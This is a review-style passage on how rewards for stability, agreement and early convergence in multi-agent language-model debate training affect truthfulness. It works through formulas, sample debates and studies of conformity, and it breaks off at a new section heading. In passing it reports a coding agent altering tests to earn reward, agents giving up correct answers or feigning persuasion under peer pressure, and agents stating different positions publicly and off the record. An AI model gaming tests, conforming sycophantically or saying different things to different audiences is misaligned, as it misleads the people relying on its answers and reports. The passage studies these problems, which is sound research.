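# Reward design for multi-agent debate training and its effect on truthfulness

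## What multi-agent debate is and how it is trained

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. It began as a way to get better answers from existing models without changing them. Researchers have since started to train models to debate, but they reward different things. Some reward a group of models for reaching the right answer. Others also reward the models for keeping to their positions and for agreeing early, sometimes without checking whether the answer is right.

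Du, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* with three agents, each a copy of the same ChatGPT model. A positive integer is written on each face of a cube, and each corner is labelled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001, and the agents had to choose the sum of the six face numbers from 18, 13, 1001 and 31. Working alone, they answered 18, 1001 and 31. Each then read the other two agents' responses and answered again, and all three chose 31. This is correct because the corner numbers add up to the product of the three sums of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

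A round is one pass in which every agent gives an answer. A flip is a change in an agent's answer between rounds, and two of the three agents flipped. Many systems take a majority vote over the last round as the group's answer. A vote before the exchange would have been a three-way tie.

*The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the following notation. The $N$ agents are numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$, and the rounds are numbered $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$. In round 0, which Du and colleagues call round 1, the agents give their answers before reading each other's. The answer of agent $i$ in round $t$ is $a_t^{(i)}$, so a flip means that $a_{t+1}^{(i)} \neq a_t^{(i)}$. The debate record $\tau$ is the set of answers from all agents in all rounds, and $\hat{y}(\tau)$ is the majority answer in round $T$. In the cube example, $N = 3$, $T = 1$, $a_0^{(1)} = \text{A}$ and $a_1^{(1)} =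 \text{D}$.

### Cooperative and adversarial debate

The cube debate is cooperative. No agent wins, and the instructions ask each one to use the others' solutions as additional advice and give an updated answer. With three agents and two rounds, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on a hundred arithmetic problems from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%. A majority vote among three agents who never read each other's answers reached only 69.0%, so most of the gain on arithmetic came from the exchange itself. On a hundred grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0% and voting 81.0%, a much smaller difference that is within the margins of error.

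Du and colleagues also tried two wordings of the instruction, and the one that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. This result bears directly on rewards for stability and early agreement, although it comes from only one 2023 model under two prompts.

Later theory gives less reason to expect the exchange itself to help. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) starts from a 2025 result on an idealised Bayesian model of debate, in which each agent's degree of belief in the correct answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Belief can rise or fall in an individual debate, but on average talk alone makes no agent more likely to be right. The paper proposes training agents to criticise what they read in a way that leans towards the correct answer, which would make belief in that answer rise on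 average from round to round.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had earlier proposed a quite different game under the same name. Two agents state their answers, which may be the same, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins while the other loses. The aim was to supervise systems whose work a human could not check unaided. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

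In cooperative debate, the group improves through agents changing their minds, but in Irving and colleagues' game, an agent that switches arguments midway concedes. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob counters with Bali. If Alice then says Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

Their one experiment even shows a benefit from fixed positions. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing six pixels in all to a judge that saw nothing else. The honest player won 74.4% of the games when the liar could adapt its story during play, and 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. But the honest player knew the answer from the start, so keeping a fixed position did it no harm. In cooperative debate, nobody knows beforehand which agent is right, and a rule against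 changing answers prevents a mistaken agent from correcting itself.

Researchers use "debate training" for both competitive and cooperative forms. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use it for training in which a solver and a critic compete before a judge that is also a language model. *Learning from Self-Debate* uses it for the cooperative form, and *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also trains on cooperative exchanges. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) state that they use "debate" in Du's cooperative sense, not Irving's competitive one. After training, a cooperative group still debates whenever it answers a question. Kenton and colleagues use the critic only to produce a better training signal, and after training they use only the solver's first response.

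### How a reward changes behaviour

A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses, and reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities by means of scored attempts. The trainer lets the model answer a question several times. A program or another model gives each attempt a number, the reward. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts scoring above some baseline become more probable and attempts scoring below it less probable, and repeats this over thousands of questions. (In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Pulici and colleagues use, the baseline comes from the other attempts at the same question.)

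In a debating group, the reward may score one agent's answer or the whole debate record. In the cube example, if the reward is 1 for a correct final vote and 0 otherwise, the record in which two agents moved to D scores 1, and training makes such moves more likely. If the reward only penalizes flips, that record scores worse than one in which the agents answer A, C and D and never change, so training would push the same three models towards repeating their answers.

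The reward is the only part of this procedure that conveys what the designer wants. Training makes any behaviour that raises the reward more likely, including behaviour the designer never wanted. Raising a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage is called reward hacking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, gives the example of a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and earns the reward by altering them.

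Designers can close some of these gaps if they anticipate them. Pulici and colleagues wanted solutions to mathematical problems to be short as well as correct, so they added a brevity bonus that runs from −0.5 for the longest attempt at a question to +0.5 for the shortest. With this bonus alone, a very short wrong answer could have earned half a point, and the model's best policy on a problem it could not solve would have been a short guess. They therefore capped the bonus at zero for wrong answers, which works only because the trainer knows the correct answers.

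If the trainer does not use the correct answers, the reward and accuracy can diverge unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model's verdict as the only reward, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising, while accuracy rose for a time and then fell.

### Correctness, truthfulness, honesty and agreement

A reward for agreement invites a particular confusion, because people often treat agreement as a sign of truth. Four properties need separate names.

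- **Agreement** is a relation between the agents: they give the same answer.
- **Correctness** is a match between the final answer and the reference answer of a test.
- **Truthfulness** is asserting what is true and not asserting what is false, in everything an agent puts forward.
- **Honesty** is saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true.

Most experiments measure correctness because a program can check it, but truthfulness is broader. Du and colleagues, for example, had agents write biographies of computer scientists. In the debate on Stephen Bourne, who wrote the Unix program known as the Bourne shell, one of the two agents also credited him with its successor, the Bourne-Again shell, which Brian Fox wrote. After one exchange, both biographies contained the error. Du and colleagues scored each biography against a list of reference facts, and they acknowledge that this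 method could miss false claims about anything not on the list. A group of agents can therefore score well even when a false claim spreads from one agent to another.

Honesty is even harder to judge. Suppose an agent completes the sentence "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is" with "Madrid", then switches to "Rome" after three other agents say Rome. The group now agrees on a wrong answer, but the agent is dishonest only if it says Rome without believing it.

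Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, staged exchanges of this kind with scripted peers. When the model gave in, they looked inside it for traces of the unspoken middle step (here, Spain). They measured how often that step ranked among the 100 most readable vocabulary items in certain layers, minus the same figure for an unrelated control. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, though that model gave in on only 8% of questions. It was 22 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 24 for Gemma-4-E4B-it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave in on 90% of questions, it was 3 points, rising to 25 when the model could not see its own earlier answer.

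Ni and Zou call what they found a represented premise, not a belief, and a model can infer Spain from the question alone even while it answers Rome. The finding therefore does not show that the agents were lying, but it does mean that a count of agents that switched answers may include some that went along without being persuaded.

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, studied the same problem using only the models' outputs. Two agents with assigned roles, such as a senior academic and a junior researcher, discussed a decision over five rounds. At each turn they gave a public statement and an "off-the-record" one that the other agent never saw. Across ten models, the public and private positions of the agent under study differed in about 3% of cases at baseline. When the scenario gave that agent something to lose by disagreeing openly,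 the figure rose to roughly 40%, ranging from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These decisions had no correct answer, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress that the off-the-record statement is just another output. Still, when agents say different things to different audiences, their public agreement is weak evidence of anything else.

Rewards for stability and agreement depend only on the agents' stated answers, so an agent that pretends to be persuaded gets the same reward as one that has found its error.

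### Truer or only firmer

There are still reasonable grounds for rewarding agents that keep their answers and settle quickly. Tang and colleagues observe that debates can repeat themselves without progress, or fail when one confident agent misleads the rest. In their measurements, agents changed their answers and disagreed more, on average, in debates that ended in a wrong answer than in debates that ended in a right one.

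Three debates between two agents in Du and colleagues' paper show what such a reward would favor. In the first, the agents count the gems in a treasure chest. In the second, they work out how many people attended a concert, given that someone overstated the number by 20% and reported 48. In the third, they find the total number of socks and dishes that two people own.

| Question | Correct answer | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Flips |
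|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems | 595 | 225 and 595 | 560 and 595 | 595 and 595 | 2 |
| Concert | 40 | 40 and 38.4 | 38.4 and 38 | 38 and 38 | 3 |
| Socks and dishes | 180 | 120 and 120 | 120 and 120 | 120 and 120 | 0 |

In the last debate, both agents give the same wrong answer in every round because both forgot to count one person's 60 dishes. The designer's standard, a reward for few flips and early agreement, would give this debate the highest possible score. It would score the gems debate lower, because one agent there needed two flips to get from 225 to the right answer. A reward for early agreement also would not separate the gems debate from the concert debate, since in both the agents disagree in rounds 0 and 1 and agree in round 2. In the concert debate, however, they agreed because the agent with the right answer gave it up.

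Three transcripts can't show how often each case occurs, but Tang and colleagues' averages suggest that stable debates reach the right answer more often than unstable ones. Those averages, however, describe agents that had not yet been rewarded for stability. An untrained group may agree early because the question is easy, so its agreement is evidence about the answer. A group trained to agree early has an incentive to do so on hard questions too, and its agreement may become less informative as the reward increases. Tang and colleagues guard against this by adding a reward for matching the known correct answer, so that agents should benefit from stability only when they are also correct. A designer needs to know whether this combination makes the agents' answers more accurate or only more firmly held, and what happens when there is no known answer to check against.

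## How stability, agreement and early convergence are scored

Tang and colleagues compare a failing group of agents to a confused person who hesitates, contradicts themselves or argues in circles. They measure three signs of this confusion: how often agents change their answers, how much they disagree with one another, and how shaky the final vote is. They first used these measures to diagnose debates among untrained models, then to build rewards. Every formula below depends on whether two answers are the same. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

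### The diagnostic measures

The flip rate for a question $q$ counts changes of answer between neighbouring rounds. If $f_t$ is the number of agents whose answers change between round $t$ and round $t+1$, the flip rate is

$$F(q) = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{T-1}}{N(T-1)}$$

An agent that moves from A to B and later back to A adds two flips. The belief revision rate compares only each agent's first and last answers, so the same agent adds nothing to it:

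$$M(q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a_0^{(i)} \neq a_T^{(i)}\big]$$

Despite its name, this rate depends on stated answers, not beliefs. Tang and colleagues combine the two as $U_{\text{intra}} = \lambda F + (1-\lambda) M$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

Disagreement between agents has its own measure, the pairwise conflict. This is the share of all pairs of agents who give different answers in round $t$:

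$$C_t(q) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big[a_t^{(i)} \neq a_t^{(j)}\big]$$

Three agents form three pairs. If they split two to one, two of the pairs disagree and $C_t = 2/3$. In a group of $N$ agents, a lone dissenter disagrees with the $N-1$ others, so $C_t = 2/N$. $U_{\text{inter}}$ is the average of $C_t$ over all $T+1$ rounds, including round 0.

The measure of the final vote, $U_{\text{sys}}$, is the average of three quantities from the last round. Let $p(y \mid \tau)$ be the share of agents whose last answer is $y$, let $K$ be the number of candidate answers, and let $\hat{y}(\tau^{-i})$ be the majority answer without agent $i$'s vote.

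$$\tilde{H}(\tau) = -\frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{y} p(y \mid \tau) \log p(y \mid \tau)$$

$$D(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_y p(y \mid \tau) < 1\Big], \qquad L(\tau) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(\tau) \neq \hat{y}(\tau^{-i})\big]$$

The normalised entropy $\tilde{H}$ is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the agents are spread evenly over the candidates. The disagreement indicator $D$ is 0 if the vote is unanimous and 1 otherwise. The leave-one-out instability $L$ is the share of agents whose absence would change the result. If five agents split four to one between two candidates, $\tilde{H}$ is 0.72, $D$ is 1 and $L$ is 0, because removing any one agent would not change the result. The average of the three scores is 0.57.

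$L$ removes an agent's vote from the final count but does not rerun the debate without that agent. If one agent persuades the other four, the last round is unanimous and $L$ is 0, even though the group might have reached a different answer without that agent.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that comes closer to capturing this kind of dependence. For three agents it is $n_{\text{eff}} = 3/(1+2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. It equals 3 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debaters amounted to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds. When the same models reconsidered for twelve rounds without seeing one another's answers, the figure was 1.70 to 2.10. Unlike $L$, this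 measure requires the correct answers and many questions.

### The three rewards

Tang and colleagues define the stability, agreement and final-decision rewards as follows, where $f_t$ is again the number of agents whose answers change between rounds $t$ and $t+1$:

$$r_{\text{intra}}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{f_0 + f_1 + \dots + f_{T-1}}{N(T-1)}$$

$$r_{\text{inter}}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{t=0}^{T} C_t, \qquad r_{\text{sys}}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\big[\tilde{H}(\tau) + D(\tau) + L(\tau)\big]$$

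The agreement reward equals $1 - U_{\text{inter}}$, and the final-decision reward equals $1 - U_{\text{sys}}$. The stability reward differs from $1 - U_{\text{intra}}$ because it omits the belief revision rate and starts counting one round earlier.

None of the three rewards uses the correct answer. Swapping every "right" and "wrong" in a debate record would leave all the equality checks, and therefore the rewards, unchanged.

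### Four debates

Four short debates illustrate this. Each has three agents ($N = 3$) and three rounds after the initial answers ($T = 3$). C stands for the correct answer and W for one particular wrong answer.

| Debate | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | $r_{\text{intra}}$ | $r_{\text{inter}}$ | $r_{\text{sys}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong throughout | W, W, W | W, W, W | W, W, W | W, W, W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
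| 2: the correct agent persuades | C, W, W | C, C, W | C, C, C | C, C, C | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 3: the correct agent gives in | C, W, W | W, W, W | W, W, W | W, W, W | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 4: correct throughout | C, C, C | C, C, C | C, C, C | C, C, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each flip lowers the stability reward by $1/(N(T-1)) = 1/6$. Debate 2 has two flips and debate 3 has one. For the agreement reward, the conflict in debate 2 is 2/3 in rounds 0 and 1 and zero afterwards, so it averages 1/3 over the four rounds. Debate 3 has conflict only in round 0, and its average is 1/6. All four debates end unanimously, so the final-decision reward is 1 in each.

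Debate 3 scores higher than debate 2 on stability and agreement, and the same on the final decision. So with any positive weights on the three rewards, a correct minority scores higher for giving in than for persuading the others, unless the designer adds a reward for being right. Debates 1 and 4 tie for the top score.

Debate 3 also converges sooner, but that explains only part of its higher reward. If both mistaken agents in debate 2 had switched in round 1, the agreement reward would have risen to 0.833, the same as in debate 3. The stability reward would have stayed at 0.667, because two agents would still have had to flip, compared with one in debate 3. With five agents, it takes four flips for the group to adopt a lone correct agent's answer, but only one for that agent to adopt the group's. The stability reward therefore favours whichever answer has the most votes at the start.

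Untrained models already tend to adopt the initial majority's answer. Batra and colleagues found that groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the majority's original answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

### Why averaging over rounds favours early agreement

Suppose a two-to-one split lasts for $s$ rounds, counting round 0, and then ends in unanimity. The agreement reward is

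$$r_{\text{inter}} = 1 - \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{s}{T+1}$$

With $T = 3$, this gives 0.833 if the split lasts one round, 0.667 if it lasts two and 0.5 if it lasts three. Each further round of disagreement lowers the reward by another sixth of a point, even if the agents spend it finding a mistake. Tang and colleagues intend this and describe the formula as rewarding early convergence over late-stage consensus. A reward of $1 - C_T$, based only on the last round, would be 1 in all four debates, so it would not penalize the agents for taking longer to agree.

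*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures the last round differently. It excludes questions on which the agents agree from the beginning, then reports the share of the remaining questions that end in full consensus and the share of those consensuses that are correct. Of the four debates above, only 2 and 3 begin in disagreement. Both end in consensus, but only one consensus is correct, so the consensus rate is 100% and the correctness rate is 50%. Together, the two rates distinguish agents being persuaded from agents merely giving in, but calculating the correctness rate requires knowing the right answers.

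The stability reward would need several times the weight of the other two rewards to make refusing to give in the better choice for a correct agent. In a fifth debate that stays at C, W, W in every round, nobody flips, so the stability reward is a full 1, but the agreement reward is only 0.333. If the correct agent gave in at round 1, as in debate 3, the group would lose 0.167 on stability but gain 0.5 on agreement and a large amount on the final decision.

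The fifth debate also shows that the final-decision reward is underspecified, because Tang and colleagues' definition of $L$ has no rule for ties. Removing one of the W votes makes the count one to one. If a tie leaves the result at W, $L$ is 0 and $r_{\text{sys}}$ is 0.361. If a tie counts as a changed result, $L$ is 2/3 and $r_{\text{sys}}$ is 0.138.

Ties and missing majorities are common enough to matter. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that after one round of standard debate, 15.2% of questions in one dataset and 14.2% in another had no majority answer, up from 0.4% and 5.6% before the debate.

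The entropy score also depends on what $K$ counts. If $K$ counts the different answers the agents gave, then unanimity makes $K = 1$ and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Tang and colleagues say that unanimity should give an entropy of 0, and the table uses that value. If $K$ instead counts all the options in a multiple-choice question, the same two-to-one split has lower entropy with five options than with two. The main text of their paper describes the entropy as covering all rounds, but the formula in the appendix uses only the last round.

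### The first change of answer

The stability reward has a flaw in its normalisation. The sum covers $T$ transitions, from round 0 to round 1 up to round $T-1$ to round $T$, so $N$ agents have $NT$ chances to flip. The formula divides by $N(T-1)$. If every agent flips at every chance,

$$r_{\text{intra}} = 1 - \frac{NT}{N(T-1)} = -\frac{1}{T-1}$$

This is −0.5 for three rounds and −0.25 for five, the number Tang and colleagues used in their main experiments. With $T = 1$, as in the cube debate that Du and colleagues ran, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

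Dividing by $NT$ would fix both problems. Debates 2 and 3 would then score 0.778 and 0.889 on stability, and their order would not change. For a fixed number of rounds, the error only makes the penalty for each flip $T/(T-1)$ times as large as it should be, or 1.5 times for three rounds and 1.25 times for five. It would matter more when comparing stability rewards across debates of different lengths.

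The diagnostic flip rate has a denominator that matches its sum, but the sum starts at $t = 1$ and omits the change from round 0 to round 1. In debate 3, the correct agent gives in between those two rounds, yet $F$ is 0. The belief revision rate does count the change, at 1/3, so $U_{\text{intra}}$ as a whole still reflects it. Tang and colleagues found that agents change their answers more in debates that fail, but they measured something different from what they later rewarded.

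The missing transition is the one in which agents first read each other's messages, and reading alone is often enough to change their answers. Batra and colleagues studied responses, from any of three rounds, in which an agent changed its answer. They made the agent answer right after it read its peers' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in a control condition where the agent reconsidered without seeing its peers' messages. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%) but also large for Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% against 12.6%).

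Groups also settle quickly. In a pilot on 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimity rose sharply in the first few rounds and had largely levelled off by round 4. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Of 651 cases that reached consensus in round 1, 96% kept it in round 2. A flip rate that counts only changes after round 1 can therefore be close to zero because most changes happened earlier.

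Scoring should still include later rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents which kept a correct answer through the first round of debate were less able to resist disagreement after the second.

### When two answers count as the same

All of these formulas assume that a program can determine whether two answers match. That is easy for a multiple-choice letter or a number, provided the agent gives one. Batra and colleagues used only these two question types and asked for the final answer in a fixed format. Even so, they found that a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) would have cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the answer, and they raised the limit to 2,048. Missing answers were most common in round 0. If a program counts a missing answer as a distinct answer, an agent that reaches the limit before answering in round 0 but answers in round 1 appears to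 have flipped.

When Ni and Zou repeated every round word for word, Qwen3.5-4B had begun answering "correct" or "identical" by round 3. A literal comparison would record this as a flip and a disagreement, although the agent may not have changed its position.

Scoring changes in free-form answers requires deciding how much difference in meaning makes a new answer. For example, "Bourne wrote the shell" and "Stephen Bourne wrote it at Bell Labs" could count as the same answer or as two answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) measured changes on 50 opinion questions, for which each agent chose from a list of options and also wrote out its position. Qian checked whether the chosen option changed and had another language model judge whether the written position had reached a new conclusion.

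Exact switches occurred in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns in two-agent debates, but a position can weaken without a switch. After Qwen3.8-27B read a peer's objection, its most likely rating of its own earlier position dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the probability of the option it had chosen barely fell. A stability reward based on options would not detect this weakening.

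Scoring agreement by what agents say about it would be worse. Agents reported strong agreement with the peer in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when Qian instructed them to seek common ground, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% when instructed to stress-test the peer's position. Yet in every set-up, agents ended on the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons. A reward for declared agreement would mostly train agents to sound friendlier. A judge model can check the declarations against the text, but its ratings introduce errors, or at least differences, of their own. Of the replies that agents had labelled "leaning agree", Qian's judge rated 19.1% to 27.7% as strong agreement.

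### Good reasons and pressure

Tang and colleagues write that an agent should keep its position unless it meets strong evidence against that position. The stability reward has no term for evidence, so it penalizes a change of position by the same amount whatever caused it.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate the causes of answer changes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its original answer. It either reconsidered alone, saw the others' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

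In 37% of the pairs, the agent changed its answer just because it had to reconsider. In 960 of the 3,277 pairs where it kept its answer, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the answers alone, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In another 487, it switched to a peer's answer only when it could read the reasoning.

| What it took to change the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
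|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading the peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

These figures give little support for repairing the score by exempting flips that follow an argument and counting only those that follow seeing how other agents voted. The agents that moved only after reading reasoning went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, while the conformists went from wrong to right slightly more often than the reverse. The comparison may understate the benefit of reasoning, because the agents it moved had already resisted the other two conditions, which may have removed the easy corrections from this group. Still, it suggests that being persuaded by an argument is a poor proxy for being corrected.

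A designer also can't rely on an agent's own explanation of why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents and found that the agents had often reached the new answer before writing any justification. The arguments they had read still mattered, however. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B either its peers' bare answers or their reasoning without the final answer, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence. In free debates, the internal traces that Ni and Zou measured did not distinguish agents that had dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one from agents that had kept their answer.

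How often models change their answers without any peers also varies widely, and a stability reward varies with it. On MMLU-Pro, the rate of change ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The prompt's wording also affects the rate. On another test, Hao and colleagues found that 8.8% of answers changed when they simply asked again and 16.7% when they told the model to reconsider. A designer could therefore raise the stability reward by editing the prompt, without changing how agents respond to each other.

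### Scoring agents one by one

The three rewards score the group as a whole, so every agent gets the same score. In debate 3, the two agents that kept their answers lose the same sixth of a point on stability as the agent that changed its answer. Tang and colleagues vary only the weights on the rewards from agent to agent.

Measures for individual agents do exist. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, define "path consistency" as

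$$\text{Consistency}_i = \sum_{k \neq i} \Pr\big(a_t^{(i)} = a_t^{(k)}\big)$$

in the notation used here. The name suggests that the score follows an agent's path through the debate, but it depends on a single round and amounts to the number of other agents who share the agent's answer. An agent that changes its mind every round can score highly if it always lands with the majority. The score is in fact pairwise conflict broken down by agent: averaged over the group and divided by $N-1$, it equals $1 - C_t$. Zhang and colleagues use it to decide whose answer the others should read last, because they found that the last position carries the most influence and they want the truth there. In round 0 of debates 2 and 3, the correct agent scores 0 and each mistaken agent scores 1, so the method would put a wrong answer in that position.

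*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) scores sycophancy instead. After each disagreement, it checks whether an agent's next answer matches what its peers said in the previous round. This flags the agent that gives in during debate 3, but it also flags the two agents in debate 2 that were right to change their minds.

Individual scores would make it clearer which agent caused a flip, but using them as rewards could put more pressure on a correct minority. Under the group reward, a two-to-one split lowers the reward for all three agents. If each agent instead received its own path consistency divided by $N-1$, the two agents in the majority would each get 0.5 for that round and the dissenter would get 0. The dissenter would raise its own score to 1 by joining them.

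## When stable, agreeing agents are right and when they are wrong

Tang and colleagues' case for their rewards rests on debates among models that nobody had trained to be stable or to agree. Tang and colleagues had five agents debate for five rounds on GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). On GSM8K, the uncertainty of the final vote, $U_{\text{sys}}$, averaged 0.67 in debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.09 in debates that ended in a right one. All three uncertainty scores were negatively correlated with accuracy on all three tests. For Qwen, the correlations were:

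| Uncertainty score | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of answer, $U_{\text{intra}}$ | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.62 |
| Disagreement, $U_{\text{inter}}$ | −0.68 | −0.71 | −0.65 |
| Final vote, $U_{\text{sys}}$ | −0.82 | −0.79 | −0.76 |

The final vote was the best predictor on every test. The correlations grew slightly stronger when Tang and colleagues had one agent deliberately introduce subtle errors.

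The two averages for GSM8K also put an upper limit on how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer. $U_{\text{sys}}$ is 0 if the last round is unanimous. Otherwise it is more than 1/3, because the disagreement indicator alone contributes a third, and at most 1. The failed debates averaged 0.67, so at most 33% of them ended unanimously. The successful debates averaged 0.09, so at least 73% of them ended unanimously. In the main experiment, the untrained group answered 68.4% of the GSM8K questions correctly. If the averages come from that group, at most about one in six unanimous debates ended on a wrong answer.

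That is evidence for the signals, although 68.4% is surprisingly low. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) got 94.0% on a sample of GSM8K from a simple vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an older model. The samples and prompts differ, but some of the failures in Tang and colleagues' debates may have had little to do with the difficulty of the reasoning. For instance, an answer that the scoring program could not read might count as both a disagreement and an error, which would strengthen the correlation.

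### Unanimous and wrong from the start

Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the agents are copies of one model. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, five copies of GPT-4o, set to choose their most probable words, disagreed on only 1,048 of 4,900 questions. A single copy was right on 75.1% of all the questions, but where the copies disagreed, individual answers were right only 36.9% of the time. These figures imply that roughly 86% of the unanimous answers were right and 14%, or about 550, were wrong. A majority vote on the first answers was wrong on 1,165 questions, so nearly half of the group's errors were on questions where all five copies agreed. If the agents kept those wrong answers throughout a debate, they would receive the maximum score on all three of Tang and colleagues' rewards.

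The usual argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, point out that language models' errors are not independent, because the models learn from similar text and so make similar mistakes. The errors of copies of one model are even less independent.

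### Right answers given up

When agents do disagree, debate can make the group less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three tests, with five repetitions. The vote after debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. Accuracy fell for all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and four on GSM8K. Many of these differences were within the margins of error, but the group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU.

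Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. To counter this, the researchers told the agents that their goal was to maximise a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The agents did not give up significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they gave up more. A designer therefore cannot get the effect of such a reward by describing it to the agents. A task reward in training might still work, because training changes a model's weights and a prompt does not.

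Hao and colleagues found a more favourable balance. In each of eight combinations of model and test, agents changed from wrong to right at least as often as from right to wrong, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. The outcome depended heavily on whether an agent had a correct peer to learn from. In 49.2% of the 1,811 cases where an agent began with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, no peer had the right answer. A majority of peers had it in only 11.3%.

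Hao and colleagues then used the answer key to choose the peers' answers. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of an agent's four peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

Individual corrections also did not improve the group's answers. On the questions where the copies disagreed, individual accuracy rose from 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone to 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. Yet the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority votes but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

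### Correct minorities

He and colleagues studied the disagreements that remain after a debate. Three models from different companies, each with its own role (one was an auditor told to resist conformity), answered 1,754 questions from six tests and debated for two rounds. In 686 debates, the final vote was two to one, and in 175 of these the lone dissenter was right. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever at least one agent held it would have raised this to 84.3%.

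If those 175 dissenters had switched to the majority's answer before the last vote, accuracy would have stayed at 74.3%, because they were already outvoted, but the agreement and final-decision rewards would have risen. An experiment that reported only accuracy and uncertainty would therefore have shown an improvement, even though the debates had lost 175 correct answers.

In one study, He and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to overturn a majority, using signs such as whether the dissenter had held its position through every round and whether it had brought new arguments. Among the cases where the classifier overturned the majority and either side was right, its decision was correct 81.2% of the time. They tuned its threshold separately on each test to get the largest net gain, so the figure may overstate its accuracy. A language model that judged the same debates did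 more harm than good. The classifier can only work if some agents still dissent in the final round, which the agreement reward penalises.

### The same answer for different reasons

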